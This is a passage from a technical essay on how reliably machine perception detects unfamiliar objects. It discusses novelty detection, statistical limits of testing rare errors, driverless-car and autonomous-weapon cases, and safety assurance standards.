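Scheirer and colleagues therefore define "open space risk", which is roughly the share of the "dog" region that lies far from all the training examples. Training should minimise

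open space risk + λ × error on the training data

where λ sets the balance between the two. Their own classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, which turns the "dog" region into a slab. This excludes the raccoon, but the slab still extends without limit in the directions parallel to its faces, and an unknown animal inside it would still count as a dog.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* extended the idea to neural networks with an extra layer, OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to no known class. OpenMax greatly reduced the number of obvious errors. Subtler errors are harder to remove, because whether an image is far from the training data depends on how one measures distance.

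### How detectors look for novelty

Out-of-distribution detection methods try to flag inputs unlike the training data. Most calculate a score for each image and flag it when the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular methods measure something other than novelty.

The simplest method flags an image if the highest softmax probability is low. This old method is still competitive with more elaborate ones on standard tests. However, it may flag a half-hidden cat that could be a dog, even if the classifier has trained on both. It may also miss the mobility scooter, which is new but gets 94%. Confidence can even rise as an object becomes stranger. If a scooter with bigger wheels doubled all three scores, to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "bicycle" would rise to 99.7%.

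Other detectors use an image's features, the list of numbers to which a network reduces the image before it scores the labels. They flag the image if its features are far from those of the training images. But a network learns features that separate its own classes from each other, and those features may not separate these classes from other things.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A network can tell a cat from a truck without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard distance method had an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

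Networks trained on 1,000 categories also had trouble telling new images from familiar ones. Even a separate classifier trained on the features of both, an advantage that a real detector would not have, could not fully separate the harder sets. Irrelevant features caused part of the error, and keeping only the most useful ones improved the distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding these features required examples of the new images, and the best features for one set made detection of other sets worse, so developers can't choose them without knowing what their system will meet.

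Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and flag an image if they disagree. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar images but not on others. They may still agree on an unfamiliar image because of what they have in common. If all of them learned from the same aeroplanes, cats and trucks, they may all call a dog a cat, and the image will not be flagged. Li and colleagues count this method among the remedies that do not solve the basic problem.

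Comparing different sensors is more promising, but it is guaranteed to identify only a limited number of faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) considers a vehicle that estimates its position and movement from satellite navigation, laser scans, cameras and motion sensors, and checks the results against each other. The paper applies a theorem about networks of processors that test one another, which shows that at least 2t + 1 units are needed to identify up to t faulty ones in every case. With three units, two correct ones can expose a faulty one, but two that are wrong in the same way make the correct one look faulty. The number of checks also matters. In an example with five units, where each checks only one neighbour, the system is guaranteed to identify only one fault.

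All these methods also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of new images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 contains something new. About 98% of its flags will be false, and at ten images a second it will raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. A car cannot brake for each of them, so its developers will raise the threshold or require several flags in a row, and either change will make the detector miss more new images.

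### When novelty detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether better methods could remove these failures. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the setting as follows. A learning method receives n training examples, all of them familiar. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from new classes. The method knows neither α nor what the new classes look like. For a detector h, the overall error is

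R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on new ones. Novelty detection is "learnable" if some method gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error as n grows, whatever combination of familiar and new inputs it faces. The combinations it might face can be all conceivable ones or a narrower set.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a "linear condition". For every α,

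lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

In other words, being as good as possible on familiar inputs must not conflict with being as good as possible on new ones.

A small example shows how the condition fails. Suppose a detector was trained on soldiers, who produce only two images, each making up half of the training data. Image A clearly shows a rifle, and image B shows a figure with something long and thin on one shoulder. The new class is farmers carrying hoes. Half of them also produce image B, and the other half produce image C, which shows the hoe's blade.

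A detector that always answers "familiar" makes no errors on soldiers, and one that always answers "new" makes none on farmers. Both of the lowest errors on the right-hand side are therefore zero. But no detector gets B right for both groups, so the left-hand side is above zero whenever both groups are present. The best answer to B depends on how common farmers are:

| Answer to image B | Overall error if 20% are farmers | Overall error if 80% are farmers |
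|---|---|---|
| "Familiar" | 10% | 40% |
| "New" | 40% | 10% |

The training data contain only soldiers, so they give no information about the number of farmers, and a million more pictures of soldiers would not help. Whichever answer the detector learns, the other would have been much better for some mixture of soldiers and farmers.

The theorem still allows a designer to be cautious and require the detector to label B as "new". The detector will then never classify a farmer as familiar, but it will also flag half the soldiers. The theorem does rule out a method that finds the best compromise without knowing the mixture.

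*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be unlearnable even without this overlap, and even if the method may use as many examples as each case needs. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and new inputs, so an image that falls between two examples could be familiar or new.

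Detection becomes learnable if every new input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then treat everything within τ of a training example as familiar and everything else as new. It never misses a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

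That number may be enormous. If ten examples cover a line, a square takes about 100 and a region with d dimensions takes about 10^d. Images have thousands of dimensions. Someone also has to know τ, which may be large between soldiers and tractors but is small or zero between soldiers and farmers seen from far away.

Fang and colleagues also prove that when familiar and new inputs do not overlap, a large enough network of a standard type can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result seems to cover digital images, because the number of possible images is finite. But that number is about 10^362,507 for a small colour picture, and the guarantee only describes what happens as the training data grow without limit, so it offers little practical assurance.

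They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere. The prospects for detection are better when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They consider it an open question when detection is feasible for new objects that resemble familiar ones.

### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models do not need a fixed list of labels. Because they are trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, they can answer "mobility scooter" without a developer having listed that label. Their training also covers many objects that would be new to a driving company's classifier.

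Researchers also use such models to help smaller systems. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that uses one model to supply labels for the known classes and another to propose labels for things outside them. The detector selects the proposed label least like the known ones. This makes the list of labels longer and better chosen, but the list can still omit an object the detector encounters.

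*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about pictures of everyday scenes and city streets, such as whether a picture contains a given object. The objects were common, but either had little to do with the picture's main subject or had an unusual form. On the harder questions, most models were 20–30% less accurate than on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o, the best commercial model tested, was 26% less accurate. Their errors were mainly missed objects. The models found around 90% of the objects in ordinary cases, but two found fewer than half in the hard ones.

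Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised three models' accuracy on the hard questions by about 10% but slightly lowered it on easier unusual cases.

These figures probably overstate the weakness of current systems. OODBench selected its hard cases by running two older models and keeping the objects that both matched poorly with the picture, so other models with similar training could be expected to do somewhat worse on them. GPT-4o and the other models tested are also well behind the best models of 2026. But the test measures only whether a model recognises an unusual object. It does not distinguish a model that misses a pedestrian but reports low confidence from one that misses him with high confidence, although the first is much safer.

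### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

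According to the board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it did not identify that she was crossing the car's path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

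At about 70 km/h, the car covers more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. With the braking of 5 m/s² from the earlier example, it could have stopped in less than 40 metres. The software had therefore detected something early enough for the car to stop.

People and bicycles are both common, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar objects might not have flagged either. The changing labels were a better warning. When an object's label changes several times in a few seconds, the system has not identified it, but the car can still slow down for it. Uber's software instead disregarded the object's earlier movement each time the label changed.

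The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) cites the board's finding that an "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the crash, so perception was not the only cause.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video showed one of its driverless cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars in December. The district reported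 more cases, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

School buses are common on American streets, and Waymo's engineers certainly knew the law. The difficulty lies in the combination of a familiar vehicle, a small sign, flashing lights and the car's own position, which may hide some of them. A detector that checks whether an image resembles the training data would probably not have flagged it. The public reports do not establish how much of the fault was in perception and how much in the software that decides what to do. But the cases after the update show that engineers can know exactly which situation causes trouble and still fail to fix it at the first attempt.

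### Ninety per cent confident

Patrick Tucker's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Defense One, 2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target detector. The detector had been trained on images of a single missile viewed at an angle. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

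The account is brief and does not give the number of trials, but the gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy is too large to dismiss. Someone who trusted the detector would expect ten errors in 100 reports and get 75. A rule to hold fire below 80% confidence might have stopped few of those errors. Only the angle and the number of missiles had changed, and a weapon would meet many much larger changes in war.

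### Civilians in wartime

According to Popular Science, *Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes conflict environments as "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and warns that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and test a system. In a 2020 sales demonstration, an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

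Holland Michel distinguishes errors that tests have revealed from errors that they have not. If soldiers know that a camera confuses trees with people, they can check for trees. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people, and nobody has seen this happen before, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Civilians are a particularly unstable class to learn because war changes how they look and what they do. A fleeing family may tie mattresses and pipes to the roof of a car, or travel by tractor. When fuel runs out, people who used to drive walk in groups along roads that only troops had been using. People who have lost their winter clothes may wear army surplus. People without gas or electricity carry axes to cut firewood, and people without running water dig. Many move at night to avoid shelling, as the villagers did in Pacholska's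 example.

Each of these changes makes civilians look less like the civilians in peacetime training data, and several make them look more like soldiers. A man with an axe on his shoulder may produce image B. The proportion of civilians to soldiers also changes, sometimes within a day, as a town empties or a column of refugees arrives. The best answer to an ambiguous image depends on this proportion, and the weapon's training data cannot supply the new value.

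The weapon itself may change how civilians behave. If people learn that drones attack anyone in the open, they will run between buildings, stay under trees and hide when they hear a motor, as fighters do. Data that an army collected before it introduced the weapon would not show civilians behaving this way, and a recent sample from another town might not either.

An army could program its weapons to treat every unfamiliar figure as a civilian, as Article 50 requires when there is doubt. This rule is sensible and would protect some people the software could not identify. But in a town full of displaced people, the detector might flag almost everyone as unfamiliar, and a commander who wanted the weapon to be useful would be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging. The rule would also not protect a woman with a spade whom the software labelled, with 94% confidence, as a soldier with a rifle.

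## How much testing can establish about rare errors

When software labels a spade as a rifle with 94% confidence, the score gives no warning of the mistake. Developers can find out how often this happens only by testing the software on people they already know to be armed or unarmed. They can estimate the error rate directly if the test produces errors, but if it produces none, they still have to work out how common errors could be.

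### The rule of three

Suppose an army stages n surrenders in front of its software, which recognises all of them. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

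p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

After 300 staged surrenders without a miss, the army can therefore say only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. Software that misses one surrender in 200 would pass the same test more than a fifth of the time. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the army would need about three million surrenders without a miss, which would take 82 years at 100 a day. If the software misses one, the upper bound after n surrenders rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the army would need about 4.7 million surrenders in total.

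Combining several of these bounds can overstate the total risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the software has four parts, and each passes its own test of 300 trials, which gives a bound of 1% on its failure rate. Adding the four bounds gives 4%. But the probability that all four parts pass is about e^(−300s), where s is the sum of the four failure rates. This probability drops to 5% when s is 1%, so the right bound on the sum is 1%.

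### What counts as a trial

The rule applies only to independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O’Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 images, but they show one surrender. If the software recognises the man in one frame, it will probably recognise him in the next, because he has hardly moved. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials m related ones are worth with the formula

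m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of them. If ρ is 0.9, the 300 frames are worth 1.1 trials. The exact bound after a single clean trial is 95%, which is useless.

Repeating a staged scene causes the same problem. Suppose ten actors each surrender 30 times in the same doorway. If the software's errors depend entirely on the actor's build and clothes, the army has run ten trials, not 300, and the bound is 26%.

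Even 300 independent trials are weak evidence about real surrenders if the actors all raise both hands as instructed and face the camera. The bound applies only to surrenders like the staged ones, just as the guarantee from conformal prediction covers only new cases from the same source as the calibration data.

### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because they calculate that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

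In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) work out how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

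Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer starts with essentially no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the system a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The observer can give it an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure only after seeing it do so for a billion hours.

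Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the problem, because the common ones tend to appear first. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, reaching an average time to failure of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it. Several versions written by separate teams are more reliable together than one alone, but not nearly as reliable as they would be if they failed independently, because an input that makes one version fail is often hard for the others too.

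These results are about extreme reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system handles one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing, or about 14 million inputs, would be enough for their target. An army testing surrender recognition this way would have the computing power, but it would also need about 14 million independent recordings of surrenders, each labeled with the correct answer.

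### From 275 million miles to Waymo

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

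Waymo reports that it had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. But 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes statistically, and it does not report them separately.

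Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with those of human drivers depends heavily on which deaths are counted. Waymo's statistics and its figures for human drivers both include crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). There are so few deaths in the data that one or two like this could change the comparison.

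Less severe crashes are common enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Three of the areas had no serious crashes at all, so we can apply the rule of three to each of them.

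| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate of serious crashes (per million miles) | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The Atlanta data alone do not show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there. Waymo had no serious crashes, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. The Austin result is borderline, and a slightly stricter test would reverse it. The Los Angeles result is convincing.

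### Disputes over the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

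Chance alone would almost never produce as few crashes as the study found for driverless Waymos. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, given in Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, and the study counted 64. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compares 89 Waymo crashes, including those 64, with more than 24 million human ones. This is not a serious problem, because a large human sample cannot make the comparison less precise.

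Jalopnik's complaint about the data cleaning is stronger. Researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, were serious enough for a person to report. A different judgement would change the 68% figure. But counting airbag deployments requires less judgement, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but nobody has good figures for how far sober drivers travel. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of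 day. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow.

I find it hard to see how these objections could explain away a reduction of 82% in injury crashes.

The result does not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than an alert, sober driver, and it may not hold on other roads or for other companies. Those companies do not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

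Crash statistics have two further limits for any system that learns. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, so the current version has driven only some of the 271.3 million. An overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Driving past a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so the violations in Austin and Atlanta barely affect the statistics. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

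### Why combat has no such record

The driving evidence is strong because every mile in normal service tests the car on real streets, among pedestrians who have no reason to try to fool it. Companies must report crashes, the police record many of them independently, and a long record of human driving provides a comparison. A city's streets also change slowly enough that last year's miles are still relevant.

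An autonomous weapon that targets people would have almost none of these advantages. A car's safety can be measured in crashes per mile, but the weapon's would have to be measured by how often it kills someone it should have spared, per encounter with a person. Armies rarely record encounters unless someone fires, and if nobody reaches the body, they may count a dead farmer as a fighter. The enemy will also look for whatever the software misses, and the next war may be in a different climate, with different clothes and weapons.

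Waymo could also start with a safety driver and expand as the results came in. Running software on live video without connecting it to a weapon would be a good way for an army to collect encounters. But somebody would still have to establish who each person was, and the people on the video would not be reacting to an armed machine.

### Ninety-nine per cent accurate

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead a commander who does not know how many of the people in an area are combatants. Suppose a drone sees 100,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants, and its detector correctly classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of non-combatants. On average, it will flag 99 combatants and 999 non-combatants, so about 91% of the people it flags will be non-combatants.

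| | People seen | Flagged as combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 100 | 99 |
| Civilians | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the detector's 1,098 flags are correct, or about 9%. It makes errors at the same rate for combatants and civilians, but there are 999 times as many civilians. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its flags would be correct, and its developers could honestly report that figure.

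For 90% of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 11 of the 99,900 civilians, or about one in 9,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take a test on about 27,000 independent civilians without one false flag. The civilians in the test would have to resemble those in the town, including those who carry spades.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first's. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 flagged combatants and only about 10 of the 999 flagged civilians, so 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both detectors mistake a spade for a rifle, the second will confirm the first one's errors.

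### What prior evidence can add

Engineers may have evidence about a system besides its test results, such as how its developers built it, how earlier versions performed, and which faults its design excludes. The rule of three uses none of this evidence. It gives almost the same bound as a Bayesian calculation that starts with every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. That is an odd starting belief about software that engineers have spent years improving. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines the use of starting beliefs based on actual knowledge instead.

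The danger is that an optimistic starting belief will decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. Assessors state only one belief that they can defend, such as a probability θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. If the target is a miss rate of at most b, which is larger than ε, the worst case is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise just above b. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the software meets the target is then at least

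θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the assessors are already 90% sure that the software misses at most one surrender in 10,000, and the target is a miss rate of at most 1%. About 75 trials without a miss then give them 95% confidence, instead of 300. If the target is one in a million and they are already 90% sure of one in 10 million, the number of trials falls from three million to about 830,000, but that is still far more surrenders than any army could stage.

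The 90% also has to come from somewhere. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other evidence, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

so 90% takes eight successes out of eight. Each of those products must have been shown to meet the same target, and the new one must be similar enough for their record to apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. For surrender recognition, there is no published record of even one success. The method also assumes, as the rule of three does, that the new trials resemble real use.

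### Simulation

A simulator can produce three million surrenders in varied light, clothes and streets without anyone acting them out. Waymo uses simulation to study crashes that are too rare to compare on the road. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

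This is useful evidence about whether the software avoids mistakes that people make. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because the sample consists of crashes that human drivers had. It leaves out, for example, a street where every human driver saw the pedestrian but a neural network would not have.

A simulation assumes that the software responds to simulated scenes as it would to real ones, and that the simulator includes everything that matters at roughly the right frequency. The second assumption sets a limit that more runs cannot overcome. If a share u of real surrenders are of kinds that the simulator leaves out, and the software might miss all of them, the bound after n clean runs is about

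3/n + u

With three million runs and u at one in 1,000, the bound is 0.1%, almost all of it from u. Using the rule of three to show that u is below one in a million would take about three million real surrenders, as many as the simulator was supposed to replace. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare.

### Testing the dangerous cases

Most miles on an empty road teach developers very little, so they can concentrate their tests on the situations where failures are likely. Let w be the share of real encounters that are dangerous, p₁ the failure rate in those, and p₂ the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate is

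w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. After 3,000 independent dangerous cases without a failure, p₁ is probably below one in 1,000, which would put the first term below one in a million. Reaching the same bound with ordinary trials would take three million without a failure.

The saving depends on p₂ being close to zero. If the software also fails in one ordinary encounter out of 100,000, the overall rate is at least ten times the one-in-a-million target, and tests of dangerous cases will not reveal those failures. Testing directly whether p₂ is below one in a million would again take three million trials. The developers need some other reason to believe that the ordinary cases are safe, such as a proof about braking or years of experience on similar roads. They can also test only the dangerous cases they have foreseen.

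The method also assumes that w is the same in use as in the calculation. Road-safety researchers can estimate how often a child runs out from behind a parked car, and publishing a company's test results will not make that happen more often. In war, w can rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten within a day if the enemy discovers a dangerous case and starts to create it deliberately. With p₁ at one in 1,000, the bound on the first term then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, although the software has not changed.

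## What evidence can be offered in place of proof

A proof about braking, a few thousand staged tests and a million miles of driving each support part of the claim that a machine is safe. An assurance case combines such partial evidence into one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases, an older form of assurance case, for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

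### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Take the vehicle that brakes for a person standing in front of it. A small assurance case for it might look like this:

- Claim: on a dry road, at up to 10 m/s, the vehicle stops before it reaches a person standing in its path.
- Argument: it will stop in time if it detects the person early enough, misjudges the distance by at most 2 metres, and has brakes that deliver 5 m/s².
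- Evidence: a proof covers the step from the distance estimate to the stop. Track tests cover detection and the distance error, and measurements cover the brakes.
- Doubts: the track tests included nobody in a wheelchair, and the team measured the brakes when they were new.

Engineers call such doubts defeaters. A defeater may be a reason to think the claim false, a reason to distrust the evidence, or a gap in the argument that would remain even if all the evidence were good. The team can remove a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt openly. It can't sensibly narrow the claim to exclude wheelchair users, because they will be on the street anyway.

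An assurance case should include only assumptions that an observation could show to be false. Li and colleagues applied this rule in their survey of assumptions, leaving out statements like "the environment behaves reasonably." "Images in use come from the same distribution as the calibration images" is a better assumption because a team can test it and say what follows if it fails.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

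In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a machine-learned component. Each of its six stages has its own template for the argument. For a pedestrian detector, the stages would go roughly as follows.

1. Scoping. The team describes the vehicle, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the detector has to help meet, such as stopping for people on a crossing.
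2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into requirements that it can test on the detector alone, for example a maximum miss rate at 50 metres, in any light the vehicle will meet and for people in any posture.
3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and checks them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It keeps separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
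4. Model learning. The developers choose a type of model, train it, test it and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Model verification. Testers with some independence from the developers check the requirements on data that the developers have not used. They can add formal methods, such as robustness certificates.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the vehicle, tests the two together, and plans for inputs that violate its assumptions and for errors by the model.

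In the second stage of AMLAS, the team uses a performance target on labelled examples in place of the missing definition of a pedestrian, and experts have to judge whether meeting that target would make the vehicle safe enough. AMLAS also takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given. If the original hazard analysis overlooked people who cross away from a crossing, as the design of Uber's test car did, a team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission. York has a companion method, SACE, for the whole system.

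### The standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, mostly concerns faults in electronic systems. Antonante and colleagues point out that a neural network can run without any such fault and still give the wrong answer for an unfamiliar image. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which come from the limits of a function that is working as designed. Its provisional 2019 edition was for cars with a human supervisor, but the full 2022 edition extends to higher levels of automation.

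ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, search for unknown ones, argue that the remaining risk is tolerable, and keep monitoring the system after release. The search can include random tests, simulation and long drives on public roads.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a comprehensive safety case but, as Antonante and colleagues note, does not prescribe any technology or method. It lists topics the case must address and common mistakes to avoid, and requires an independent assessment. Its main tool for unknown hazards is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that the developers attach to a claim. If the case claims that the car almost never passes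 a stopped school bus, several violations in a single month would show that the claim is wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI components in road vehicles. Developers following it set safety requirements for the AI component, control the data throughout their life, make an assurance argument and monitor the component in use. They address unknown hazards mainly by analysing what could be missing from the data and responding to errors found later. The document is provisional, and ISO normally reviews such documents after three years. In 2025 ISO also published ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole.

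Nobody can list unknown hazards, but engineers can estimate how often a new kind of situation will appear. If a fleet has logged 100,000 encounters, and 50 kinds of encounter have each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind never seen before is about

50 / 100,000 = 0.05%

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Like conformal prediction, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It also does not indicate how dangerous the new kinds will be.

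None of these documents sets an acceptable number of missed pedestrians, and none was written for weapons. An army could use the methods, but it would get much less of the feedback they depend on.

### Limits on place, time and target type

Developers can also reduce the range of situations that perception has to handle. An operational design domain states the places, times and conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the claim covers only those. A robot that never leaves a warehouse does not have to recognise traffic lights. The ICRC wants similar limits in a treaty, but engineers have reason to adopt them even without one.

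A limit meant to reduce reliance on perception is most useful if the machine can enforce it without that perception. A clock can enforce a time limit. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and has power for 320 seconds cannot travel more than 6.4 km, ignoring wind, whatever its camera shows. Enforcing a boundary on a map requires an estimate of the drone's position, which an enemy may be able to jam or falsify. Limits on target type give the least independent protection, because the software has to recognise the type to enforce them.

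A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 combined several limits on an autonomous drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors searched for about 200 seconds and ranked the targets it found. It then flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio contact. People had set the mission's parameters in advance, and a pilot stood by. According to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone also relied on a human-drawn map, which Tom's Hardware does not mention.

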